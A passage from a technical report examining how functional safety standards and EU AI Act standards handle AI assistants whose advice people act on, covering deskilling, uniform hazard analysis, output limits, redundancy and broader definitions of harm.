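One form of slow damage is uniform judgment. In Siddique's calculation for three engineers and an AI, 12% of the hazards stay hidden from everyone because they all share the same blind spots, so adding more engineers can't raise the share found above 88%. The 12% is another assumption, but the calculation shows why variety matters. Today, an outside assessor or a competitor's engineers may notice what one team has missed. If they all start from the same AI assistant's list of hazards, they will tend to miss the same things.

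Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a related effect in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to each other. AI might likewise improve each company's hazard analysis while causing the industry as a whole to overlook more of the same dangers. Using several models could preserve some variety. When Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool on ordinary hardware with identical settings, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45.

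Language models can also change people's opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Some of this persuasion comes from ordinary misleading output, but a model could also shift opinion using only true facts, by choosing which ones to mention. Even a small shift in millions of people's views on a vaccine could lead to deaths.

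People may also stop trusting sources that deserve it. In *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the report was in writing, but had little effect when it was on video. Such claims may work better against video as people learn how easily AI can fake it. Similarly, a technician in a plant might ignore a genuine safety bulletin because it looks AI-generated.

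Such effects get harder to measure as AI spreads. The Polish researchers could compare their doctors with the same doctors a few months earlier. Once everyone in a profession has trained with AI, researchers will have no unexposed group to show what people could have done without it.

### The five conditions for each case

| Condition | Weaker performance without AI | Narrowed hazard analysis | Population effects |
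|---|---|---|---|
| The standard counts the harm | only a later injury | only a later injury | only a later injury, and hard to trace |
| The use of AI counts as a cause | yes, if it weakens a check the plant relies on | yes, as a source of mistakes in the safety design | hardly, because no particular system is at fault |
| Analysts can write down the path in advance | yes | yes, but not which hazard will be missing | only in outline |
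| They can estimate the risk | yes, with tests of people working without AI | not yet | no |
| They can specify and verify a measure | yes, such as regular practice and a minimum score | yes, such as an engineer's own list before the AI's | not within one company |

The second condition is the hardest to interpret. IEC's broad definition of a hazard could include a slow decline in people's abilities, but the vehicle standards require malfunctioning or hazardous behavior, and an AI that is off or correct shows neither. The closest concept in ISO 21448 is indirect misuse, such as not watching the road, but this covers the driver's behavior at one moment and leaves out the effect of years of assisted driving on the driver's ability.

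For narrowed hazard analysis, the fifth condition is easier to meet than the fourth. A company can use dated files to verify that its engineers finished their own list first, but nobody can yet say how much risk this removes. In functional safety, it is often acceptable to handle design errors the same way, by showing that a step was done without measuring how much risk it removes.

Population effects fail most of the conditions. They have no equipment under control and no owner who could carry out an analysis.

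### Recording lost skill as a failing barrier

The best argument for handling loss of skill within functional safety is that engineers already deal with protection that gets worse over time. A relief valve corrodes, so the plant tests it at intervals and repairs it if it sticks. If a plant counts a technician's check as protection, it could treat the technician's skill the same way.

At the plant that has to reduce its risk by a factor of 60, suppose a second technician reads the plate on each tank and misses only 1 wrong limit in 10. This check reduces the risk by a factor of 10, so automatic protection has to supply the remaining factor of 6. After two years with a reliable AI assistant, the technician has become careless and misses 4 in 10. The check then supplies only a factor of 2.5, and automatic protection has to supply a factor of 24. The required protection has risen from below the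 SIL scale to SIL 1, although no equipment has changed and the AI has made no mistakes.

The plant could enter this decline in its hazard log and test for it by occasionally inserting a wrong limit. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. For hospitals, van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

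Okumura and colleagues used the cumulative sum, a statistical method that suits this kind of monitoring. Suppose a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of examinations. Each examination with an adenoma adds 0.72 to a running total, and each one without subtracts 0.28, so the total stays at zero on average. If the doctor's rate drops to 22%, the total falls by an average of 0.06 per examination. It would be down by about 6 after 100 examinations, which could easily be chance, and by about 24 after 400, which would rarely happen by chance. The method needs many cases, so it works for a busy doctor, but a technician who checks a pressure limit twice a year would need inserted tests.

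The event to analyze is a wrong limit that gets past the technician, and the technician's loss of skill makes that event more likely. One could object that the loss isn't itself a hazardous event because nobody can say when the technician stopped being able to judge a limit, but corrosion has no exact date either.

Exposure is a more serious difficulty because ISO 26262 rates how often a driving situation occurs, while loss of skill depends on how long someone has used the AI and how recently they practiced without it, which no class on the scale captures. The evidence doesn't provide a figure either, with an apparent decline within three months in Poland and none in three years in Japan. A plant therefore has no good basis for choosing between monthly and yearly tests. It could start with frequent tests and space them out if scores hold steady.

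A decline also has many possible causes. In the Polish clinics, it may have come from the AI, from heavier workloads or from chance. The plant can record in the hazard log that a barrier has weakened without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to fix the barrier. Practice without AI won't help a doctor who misses adenomas because the clinic allows too little time for each patient.

Monitoring also detects decline only in the skills a plant has chosen to test. A plant may test whether technicians can read a plate and never notice that they can no longer tell when a gauge is faulty. A technician who has used the assistant since the start of training also has no earlier unaided performance to compare with, so the plant has to set a minimum score that everyone must reach without AI. To set that score, it must decide how much unaided skill the job still requires.

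## What the new functional safety drafts do with AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has few rules that a plant could apply to its AI assistant. Committees have since published or drafted several documents on AI in safety systems. The table shows the status of each as of early December 2026.

| Document | What it is | Stage | Does it cover advice that people act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | technical report, with no binding requirements | published in January 2024 | only at the edges |
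| IEC 61508, third edition | general functional safety standard | final vote closed in November 2026, not yet published | if the advice belongs to a safety function, and perhaps if it helps to configure one |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | technical specification on AI | draft | probably in the same cases |
| EN 50716, amendment A1 | guidance for railway software | members' comment period closed in June 2026 | only advice to software developers |
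| ISO/PAS 8800-1 and 8800-2 | successor to ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | early project | no public text yet |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | proposed aviation specifications | consulted on from November 2025 | yes |

### Where TR 5469 puts an AI that only informs

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Technical reports are not binding, but the later drafts take their classes of AI from this one, and Ladkin's account of AI as an oracle starts from it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints it unchanged.

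The report covers three uses of AI. AI can carry out a safety function itself, as when a camera system stops a robot because someone has come too close. It can control equipment that conventional protection guards. Engineers can also use it to design and develop a safety function. These uses do not include advising the person running the plant.

The report covers only protective devices and "makes no provision" of methods for AI in safe design or user information. This omission follows from the usual ranking of protective measures, which puts information for users last. An assistant that answers questions from the tank's operating manual gives users information, so the report seems to leave it out.

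But information can also weaken a protective device, as the wrong pressure limit did. For such cases the report has six usage levels, which describe how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples here apply them to the tank:

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | in the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | AI closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | in the safety system, where it can't | AI looks for signs of a faulty pressure sensor |
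| B1 | only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI drafts code for the shutdown |
| B2 | only in development, for a function that can't | AI drafts code for a pressure display |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI runs the tank in a way that triggers the shutdown more often |
| D | outside it and unable to affect it | AI plans gas deliveries on a separate computer |

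If the plant counts it as part of the safety function, an assistant that monitors the pressure and recommends when an operator should close the valve would probably be at A2, because the operator makes the decision. A2 may understate the assistant's influence if the operator has to follow every recommendation, as with the mandatory version of the sepsis alarm.

The assistant that supplied the wrong limit fits best at level C, since its answer changed a safety function it isn't part of. The level for a chatbot on the technician's phone is easier to get wrong. Engineers can assign level D if they have segregated the AI well enough, for example in a "sandbox" that keeps it away from the safety software. The phone looks fully segregated because no cable or network connects it to the shutdown, but a sandbox doesn't stop the technician from reading "25 bar" on the phone and typing it into the controller.

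The choice between C and D matters because it determines which kinds of AI a plant can use. The report sorts AI into three classes:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand.
- Class II is AI for which the existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
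- Class III is AI for which nobody yet knows such methods.

Deep learning models likely fall in class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be in class I. A language model that answers open questions probably belongs in class III for now. It might reach class II if it were used only to pick a limit from a register of 40 tanks, because engineers could test it on every tank.

At level D, existing safety methods are enough for all three classes, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At every other level, the report offers no adequate set of methods for class III. A plant that assigns the phone chatbot to level D therefore needs only existing safety methods, but if it assigns the same chatbot to level C, the report doesn't provide adequate methods for making it safe.

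The report does consider one kind of system that informs people. It suggests that a simulation could help a human supervisor by showing what would happen after each possible decision, and places this aid at level C or D. It also warns that human supervision sometimes doesn't reduce risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car is right to drive slowly because there is black ice on the road, but the driver supervising it doesn't know about the ice, can't see why the car is going so slowly, and creates a danger by taking over.

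### What the third edition of IEC 61508 leaves for class III

IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the general requirements, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440". It mentions class III software only in a note that SILs can apply to the hardware running it.

An engineer could therefore claim SIL 2 for the processor that runs a language model, but not for the model's answers. The claim would mean that the chip rarely fails, and even a chip that never failed would still deliver the model's answer of "25 bar" every time.

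The draft of Part 3, on software, is harder to interpret. IEC writes that it "does apply" to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon without saying whether it applies to them. Some words are probably missing, perhaps "does not apply to", because read literally, Part 3 would cover all three classes and contradict Part 1.

The cross-references disagree too. Part 1 places the definitions of the three classes in clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, and Part 3 places them in 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the draft of Part 4, IEC uses 3.2.17 for a different term, so Part 3 seems to have the right numbers. The committee evidently hadn't finished aligning the parts. The free preview of Part 4 stops before the definitions, and the public summaries of the final text don't make clear what Part 3 covers.

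If Part 1 is the better guide, engineers have no way to claim a SIL for class III software. The plant can still give its technicians a language model, but the shutdown and the relief valve have to provide all the risk reduction.

Part 3 also counts "human-computer interface functions" as safety-related software when they form part of a safety-related system. If a manufacturer used a language model to word the warnings on the tank's alarm panel, the standard would cover the model. This provision would not cover the assistant on the technician's tablet.

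The assistant might count as a tool under Part 3, which has requirements for tools that people use to "develop and configure" a safety-related system. Entering the shutdown's pressure limit is configuration, and the technician used the assistant to do it. The IEC probably had engineering software in mind rather than a chatbot, but a plant could reasonably read Part 3 this way.

The draft contains a new binding annex, Annex H, on confidence in support tools. The annex's contents list in IEC's preview includes planning how to use a tool, classifying it "in the usage context" and documenting it for users. Classification by use would suit AI better than the current classes T1 to T3, because an assistant that drafts a hazard analysis could then be treated more strictly than a text editor. The preview ends before the criteria, so it is too early to say whether the annex will treat such an assistant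 more strictly.

Part 4 adds a distinction between direct and indirect verification of tool output. Verification is indirect if it depends on another software tool or takes place only after engineers have combined the output with other parts of the system; otherwise it is direct. Reading the plate on the tank is direct verification of the assistant's answer. Asking a second chatbot is indirect, and may repeat the error.

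### Human factors and human error

The draft of Part 4 has new entries for both terms. IEC describes human factors as covering usability and the interaction between people and products, services and systems, "both real and virtual". That description easily includes a conversation with an AI assistant.

The draft defines human error as a "discrepancy between the human action taken or omitted, and the intended or required". The technician entered 25 bar, as he intended, but the tank required 10 bar, so he made a human error under this definition. Analysts can therefore record the event, but they can easily record it as the technician's mistake and stop there, when they also need to know where he got the number.

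The result changes if the plant's procedure requires technicians to use the assistant's figure. The technician has then followed the procedure, even though his action was wrong for the tank. Analysts would have to decide whether the definition refers to what the procedure requires or to what the tank needs.

Few requirements use the new terms, which limits what the terms can achieve. According to IEC's summary of the final text of Part 1, the requirements related to AI, human factors and security are "limited to the hazard and risk analysis", with references to outside guidance for the rest. When plants look for hazards, they will therefore have to consider how people might act on wrong advice, but the standard will contain little guidance on designing an assistant that people use well.

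The final text also has more detailed requirements on people's competence, which the list of changes in the 2025 draft did not include. The summary gives no details of these requirements, but they might help with loss of skill if competence means being able to do the job without AI.

Part 1 also adds a binding annex on how independent people must be to verify, validate, audit or assess a system. Such rules usually require the checker to be a different person or to work for a different department or organization. An outside assessor could satisfy them and still consult the same AI model as the engineers being assessed.

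IEC has not published the third edition yet. It registered the final text of Part 3 on June 1, 2026, according to its project record. Voting on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed in November. Catalogue entries already use the name "IEC 61508-3:2026", which makes Part 3 look published, but IEC's records still list Parts 2 and 3 as in development after the vote. *Standards Development*, by the 61508 Association, a British industry group, forecasts publication in early 2027. That forecast may be unreliable, because the same page gives early 2026 for a draft that IEC had already circulated in February 2025.

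### TS 22440 and its annex on AI tools

The third edition relies on TS 22440 for class II, so the specification will determine what engineers have to do for many neural networks. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing them, according to BSI, the British standards body.

The series is still in draft. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026. If IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer engineers with class II software to an unpublished document.

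DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, gives a scope that resembles TR 5469's but differs in two ways that matter for advice. One is that TR 5469 covers conventional protection for "AI controlled equipment", while the new scope covers such protection for "a system using AI technology", which is broader. An AI assistant doesn't control the tank, but a plant whose technicians rely on one could be a system that uses AI. A controller that rejects settings above 10 bar would then be the kind of protection the specification covers.

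The other difference is that the specification covers AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions, while TR 5469 mentions only design and development. An AI that checks an engineer's work can mislead by wrongly reporting that every test has passed, and the engineer may then never look at the one that failed.

BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects as Part 1. DIN's entry lists the kinds of requirements in Part 1, including processes, methods and architectures, and says engineers should use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that already apply. None of these public entries contains the requirements themselves, so TR 5469 is the best available guide to the measures the specification is likely to require.

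The specification also has an annex on AI tools, which Siddique calls Annex C. Workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list it as "Appendix C about AI Tool Classification and Qualification" (*AI-based Tooling*, 2026). The slides still labeled the specification a draft in June 2026.

The title suggests a process like the one ISO 26262 has for tools, but the slides don't give the criteria. If the criteria depend on whether a person can spot wrong output, as Siddique reports, the annex will do little about hazards missing from an AI's list.

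### Railways

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, lists AI in its table of software design techniques. Some users misunderstood what this entry allowed, so the European committee CENELEC drafted an amendment. It adds notes and guidance but no new technical requirements. CENELEC members could comment until June 26, 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *Railway Applications* gives April 2027 as the planned publication date.

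CENELEC explains its caution by listing four problems with machine learning in safety software that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

1. The training data have to be complete and accurate enough that an unfamiliar situation is very unlikely.
2. Engineers can't see how the trained software works, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered.
3. They have to show that it learned the right function, although its main advantage is that it handles cases nobody specified.
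4. An attacker can fool it, and it may have learned patterns that have nothing to do with causes.

The third problem is especially hard for an assistant. People want a language model because it can answer questions its developers didn't anticipate, but nobody has checked its answers to those questions.

The amendment is more permissive about AI used as a tool. It states that the table of design techniques doesn't directly apply to support tools or to producing source code and application data. Its examples of such use include generating code from a written specification, drafting test cases and comparing test results with expected results.

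Application data are the facts that adapt general software to a particular place, such as the speed limits on a line. Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to compile them and it lists 120 km/h for a curve with a limit of 80. This is the same kind of error as the wrong pressure limit. The standard's ordinary requirements for tools and checking still apply, and the engineer's colleagues may well catch the error, but the entry on AI in the design table won't help them catch it.

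For tools that run in the cloud, the draft recommends recording the version of the model and perhaps keeping a local copy. This matters when an answer is found to be wrong a year later and engineers want to know what else the same version got wrong. According to the catalogue's summary, the guidance on AI tools also covers validating their output, keeping people's roles independent and maintaining competence, but the preview doesn't include those clauses. The amendment has nothing specific for signallers or train drivers who ask an AI for advice.

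### Cars and aircraft

The successor to ISO/PAS 8800 is to have a part on general requirements as well as the one on vocabulary. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026), a list of new projects, includes proposals for both parts, dated February 10, 2026.

Both could help with in-car assistants, though neither has a public draft. One sentence in the vocabulary could settle whether a spoken answer about a brake warning counts as vehicle behavior. A general requirement to include assistants in the hazard analysis would give engineers a basis for setting a target for that answer.

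Aviation has gone furthest in treating advice as a category of its own. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sorts AI by its relationship with the person using it:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyzes information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | helps people get information, analyze it or make decisions |
| 2 | cooperates with people and can decide or act automatically under their oversight |
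| 3 | operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

EASA starts from the fact that somebody uses an AI's output, and puts a system that recommends a diversion airport to a pilot at level 1. Under TR 5469, engineers would have to work out whether that system was part of a safety function before they knew whether any guidance applied.

EASA published its first proposal for detailed AI specifications on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which has its own standards program. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on human factors as well as on the AI itself. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to add the general framework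 to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

The first proposal covers only machine learning from data, with or without labeled examples. EASA intends to add generative AI later. A system that predicts turbulence and suggests a new altitude could therefore be covered now, but a chatbot that answers a pilot's questions in sentences would not be covered until then. EASA also put out a third issue of its technical guidance, a concept paper, for ten weeks of comments. The new issue adds level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

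Aircraft engineers will also have an industry standard, ED-324 (also known as ARP6983). ELISA's slides list its planned publication date as the end of 2026.

### Limits on what the AI can output

Misleading advice meets the fifth condition only if engineers can specify a measure against it and verify that the measure works. TR 5469 describes several measures built around the AI, on the principle that a system should tolerate failures rather than rely only on better AI. Most of these measures are designed for AI output that goes to a machine.

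The simplest safeguard is a limit. A conventional function determines which outputs are acceptable in the current situation and blocks the rest. Suppose an AI recommends a shutdown pressure for the tank between 7 and 10 bar. A low setting causes needless shutdowns, and a high one leaves less safety margin. If the controller accepts nothing above 10 bar, the AI can still choose a poor setting, but not a dangerously high one. Testers can verify the limit by entering 11, 25 and 2,500 bar.

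The Bureau of Indian Standards document warns that a limit on the AI can be so tight that the AI only mimics it, which makes the AI pointless. This happens when the technician asks just for the tank's limit, because software that can check the answer already contains it.

Limits are much harder to apply to sentences than to pressures. Pressures have an order, so one limit can exclude everything above 10 bar, but opposite instructions such as "open the valve" and "don't open the valve" can differ by one word. A filter that blocks every answer with a number above 10 would also block "never set this tank to 25 bar", yet it would allow "set it to two and a half times the usual limit".

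It is therefore better to put the limit in the controller, where advice becomes action, but this works for only some actions. If the assistant tells a technician that the air inside an empty tank is safe to breathe, the controller has no number to reject. The plant could fit the hatch with a lock that opens only when a gas detector gives a safe reading. But it would have to foresee each such action and pay for a lock, and technicians could bypass many of these locks with a wrench.

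A more promising approach is to have the AI choose from approved text instead of writing its own. Suppose a plant has 12 approved procedures for high pressure. The language model picks one based on the operator's description, and ordinary software displays the approved text. The model can no longer invent a step, but it can still pick the wrong procedure, so the software also removes any that would be dangerous in the plant's current state, such as one that relies on a relief valve that is out for repair. With 20 relevant plant states, testers have 240 combinations to check, which is feasible.

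### Detection, redundancy and fallback

Other measures depend on noticing that the AI may be wrong. A monitor can look for inputs unlike anything in the training data, which for a camera might include fog. With a language model, such a monitor could miss a question like "What is the limit for tank 14?", because the question looks ordinary even if nothing in the training data mentions tank 14.

A monitor can also use the AI's own confidence, but the report notes that classifiers often fail silently, giving "incorrect but confident outputs". A separate component can instead estimate how uncertain each output is. The report suggests showing this estimate to people so that they can judge the AI's proposal. This is one of the few measures that apply directly to AI advice. The traffic-light signal that Qazi and colleagues tested on physicians used a similar idea. The benefit of such a signal depends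 on how people respond to it, so engineers would have to test users' responses as well as the software.

Redundancy means running several AI models and comparing their outputs. Suppose three models each give a dangerous answer to 0.5% of questions, and software shows an answer only if at least two agree. If the errors are independent, two or more models are wrong on the same question about 0.0075% of the time. That is 67 times less often than a single model, slightly better than the 60-fold reduction the plant in the earlier estimate needed.

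Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as a misprint in a manual that all three were trained on. All three then make the same mistake on 0.05% of questions, and the total improvement drops to a factor of about 9. These figures are invented, but engineers know the problem well from hardware, where they call it common cause failure. The report recommends using different teams, training data and labeling rules to reduce it. A plant that buys three commercial language models has little control over any of these.

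Voting also requires software to recognize when two answers agree. This is easy for values such as "10 bar" and "25 bar", but harder for shift summaries, because two good ones may have no sentence in common. If two summaries both leave out a disabled relief valve, a comparison would find that they agree despite the omission.

Fallback means switching to something safer when a monitor detects trouble. A machine might cut the power or hand over to a simpler controller. An assistant could decline to answer and show the page of the manual instead. The technician setting up the tank would lose a few minutes that way. An operator watching the pressure rise may not have that long, so the fallback there has to be a conventional alarm with a written response.

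Timing is a further difficulty. When a backup controller takes over, the AI's last command stops mattering once the equipment responds to the new one. But a person who has read "25 bar" still remembers it after the answer disappears from the screen. A monitor that checks advice therefore has to finish before anyone sees the answer, or send a correction and make sure the person reads it.

### Testing, and what remains for open advice

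Where none of these measures is enough, engineers can at least estimate how often the AI is wrong. The report recommends including rare but dangerous cases in the tests according to their risk, not their frequency. Suppose one question in 200 concerns a shutdown setting, but these questions account for half of the plant's risk from the assistant. A random sample of 600 questions would include about three of them, and engineers could learn almost nothing from three correct answers. A sample of the same size weighted by risk would include 300. If the assistant answered all 300 correctly, engineers could be 95% confident that the assistant's error rate on shutdown settings was below about 1%, as long as staff keep asking similar questions.

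Whether the fifth condition holds therefore depends on the kind of advice:

| Advice | Measure that engineers can specify | How they can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| A setting for a controller | the controller rejects unsafe values | enter unsafe values on purpose |
| A choice among approved procedures | the AI picks, and software shows only those that are safe in the current plant state | test every procedure in every relevant state |
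| A summary with required contents | software compares it with the maintenance records and adds any disabled protective device | leave devices out on purpose |
| An answer to any question | refusal on named topics, with a warning or referral | sample tests, which can't cover every question |

In the first three rows, conventional software provides the protection, and the safety case doesn't need the language model to be right. Engineers could build all three under the current edition of IEC 61508. In the last row, the plant depends on the model and on the person reading its answer. The public parts of the new drafts contain no measure for that case that engineers could verify as they verify that a blade stops within one second.

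## Standards that count more than physical harm

Suppose a benefits agency puts an AI adviser on its website. A woman with a part-time job asks whether she can get help with her rent. She qualifies, because eligibility depends only on income, but the adviser tells her that people with jobs don't. She never applies, and she loses €200 a month. A safety engineer working to IEC 61508 would find no harm to analyze, because the mistake causes no injury or property damage.

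Other standards keep the steps of a hazard analysis but widen the definition of harm to include losses like hers.

### Robots that deceive

BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that BSI published in 2016, covers more than physical harm. *RoboTed* (2020), a case study of an imaginary smart teddy bear, reports that the guide defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. The guide calls a potential source of such harm an ethical hazard and describes 20 of them, including deception, loss of trust, addiction to the robot and invasion of privacy.

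This definition is wide enough to cover some false beliefs. If a care robot convinces a lonely man that it loves him, the belief may count as ethical harm even if he has not fallen ill, because it is likely to damage his well-being. But the robot's words are also likely to damage his well-being, which makes hazard and harm hard to tell apart.

The main table in BS 8611 is much like a hazard log. Each row names a hazard, the risk it creates, a measure against it and a way to check the measure. A trade article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, reproduces the row for a robot that trusts the wrong person. The risk is malicious or inadequate human control, the measure is a model of appropriate control, and the check is software verification and expert guidance. The guide also lists the opposite problem, people who trust the robot too much.

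Software tests can show that a robot ignores commands from strangers, but not whether its affectionate voice deceives anyone. Two experts might disagree about the voice because they have different users in mind. A voice that amuses a student may convince a resident with dementia that a relative is in the room. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) argues that ethical hazards affect groups of people differently, and offers techniques for finding these hazards.

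The wider definition also covers ordinary safety work. According to StandICT.eu's *Robots and robotic devices*, BS 8611 treats physical hazards as ethical hazards too, because most of them cause fear and stress. The catalogue entry for BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) shows that a new edition replaced the first in March 2023.

### Standards for the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards that explain how. Drafts of these standards have "pr" in their names.

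| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | quality management | published, and in effect as a harmonized standard since October 14 |
| prEN 18228 | risk management | draft, with publication forecast for March 30, 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | logging | draft, with publication forecast for May 30, 2027 |

A "harmonized" standard is one that the European standards bodies adopt at the European Commission's request to support EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the part of the Act it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the October date for EN 18286. The enquiry draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), lets providers use other standards or their own technical solutions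 instead, if they document and justify them.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organizes its work, including staff competence, supplier checks and incident reports. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". But a well-organized company can still misjudge how a wrong answer will affect someone. Hazard analysis falls under prEN 18228.

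That draft could still change. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 that explicitly considers vulnerable people. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their members in May 2026. Germany's public comment period ended only on November 11, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The forecast of March 2027 comes from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*.

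Providers don't need the standard yet because the EU has postponed the duties that the standard supports. These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety laws already regulate. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives the late standards as one reason for the delay.

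If prEN 18228 comes out on time and the Commission cites it about three months later, as it did with EN 18286, providers of benefits systems will have roughly five months to use it before their duties under the Act's high-risk rules begin. Until then, those rules don't require anyone to analyze the adviser's mistakes.

### Harm that the victim never notices

prEN 18228 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, like Guide 51, and sets no condition about faults. A wrong answer from an adviser that works exactly as designed can therefore be a hazard.

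The draft departs from functional safety in its definition of harm, which CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the logging draft, reproduces. Harm is injury or damage to health, or physical, psychological, societal or economic "interference with fundamental rights". It counts "irrespective of the rightsholder's awareness", which matters for the woman who asked about her rent, because she may never find out that she qualified.

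The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognizes an entitlement to social security and social assistance, so wrongly refusing someone a benefit could well interfere with a fundamental right. The wrongful arrest and the lost pension, which the functional safety standards leave out, could also count. A false belief that affects nobody's health or rights would still not count, nor would a technician's fading ability to judge a pressure limit, since there is no obvious fundamental right to keep a skill.

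The new definition is narrower than IEC 61508's in one respect. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 counted any damage to property or the environment as harm, but under the May 2026 wording, such damage counts only if it can lead to injury, illness or interference with rights. A gas tank bursting in an empty field might therefore not count as harm, unless analysts treat the loss of the tank as interference with the owner's right to property.

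Risk is still the probability of harm combined with its severity. For risks to rights, CEN-CENELEC lists factors for judging severity: the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people affected, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The definition "does not imply numerical measure of severity", and the draft gives no formula for combining them.

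### Risks to the organization and effects on people

Two international guides sound similar to prEN 18228 but address different questions. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk within an organization. It builds on ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad.

For the benefits agency, the objectives might include staying within budget, answering questions quickly and treating people fairly. The adviser's wrong refusals are unfair to eligible people but help the agency stay within budget, because it pays out less. A product hazard analysis covers the eligible person's loss but not the agency's saving.

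Under ISO/IEC 23894, organizations should consider effects on individuals and society, so a conscientious agency would record the refusals as a problem. But it would list them in the same risk register as a delayed software contract or bad press, and managers would decide which to deal with first. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of prEN 18228, rules out this use by stating that it isn't intended for "managing risk faced by organizations".

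ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. An assessor describes the system and its foreseeable uses, identifies the people it affects, and records benefits as well as harms. The agency's assessor might note that the adviser answers at midnight, that it helps people too embarrassed to ask a caseworker, and that it may mislead people who describe their circumstances in unusual ways. Such an assessment can cover more than a hazard analysis does, but the guide sets no threshold at which the agency must change the adviser or switch it off.

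### Grading chatbot answers by category

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses "hazard" in yet another sense. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, sorts unsafe chatbot responses into 12 hazard categories. Some concern physical harm, such as violent crimes and suicide, while others, such as defamation and privacy, do not. A third group depends on context and includes "specialized advice", which covers health, legal, financial and election matters.

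In the benchmark, a hazard category is a type of response. Testers send the chatbot many prompts, count the responses that break the rules for each category, and compare the results with those of reference models. Unlike engineers who trace a hazard to an injury, they don't have to find out who might act on a response or what would happen to them. They can therefore test a general chatbot, whose developer can't list its users or their tasks.

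As a result, the benchmark can't measure how dangerous a particular answer is. Bad tips about savings accounts and insulin can fall into the same category. The specialized advice category is also mainly about whether a chatbot should give such advice, or give it without suitable caution. A chatbot could meet the benchmark's standard by telling the woman to consult a professional, and she might still not get the benefit.

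### Rating harms that aren't injuries

Some researchers have tried to keep the structure of a safety engineer's risk table while adding other harms. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adapts a table from a US military safety standard. The severity categories include errors that matter to people even if nobody is hurt:

| Category | Examples of what it covers |
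|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | death, permanent total disability |
| 2, critical | manipulation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; "consequential error to many individuals" |
| 3, major | injury, or consequential error to a few individuals |
| 4, minor | injury or consequential error with no long-term harm |

Analysts combine the severity category with one of five frequency levels, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf's template, for example, assigns 2B (critical and probable) to a classifier that misses skin cancer on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples.

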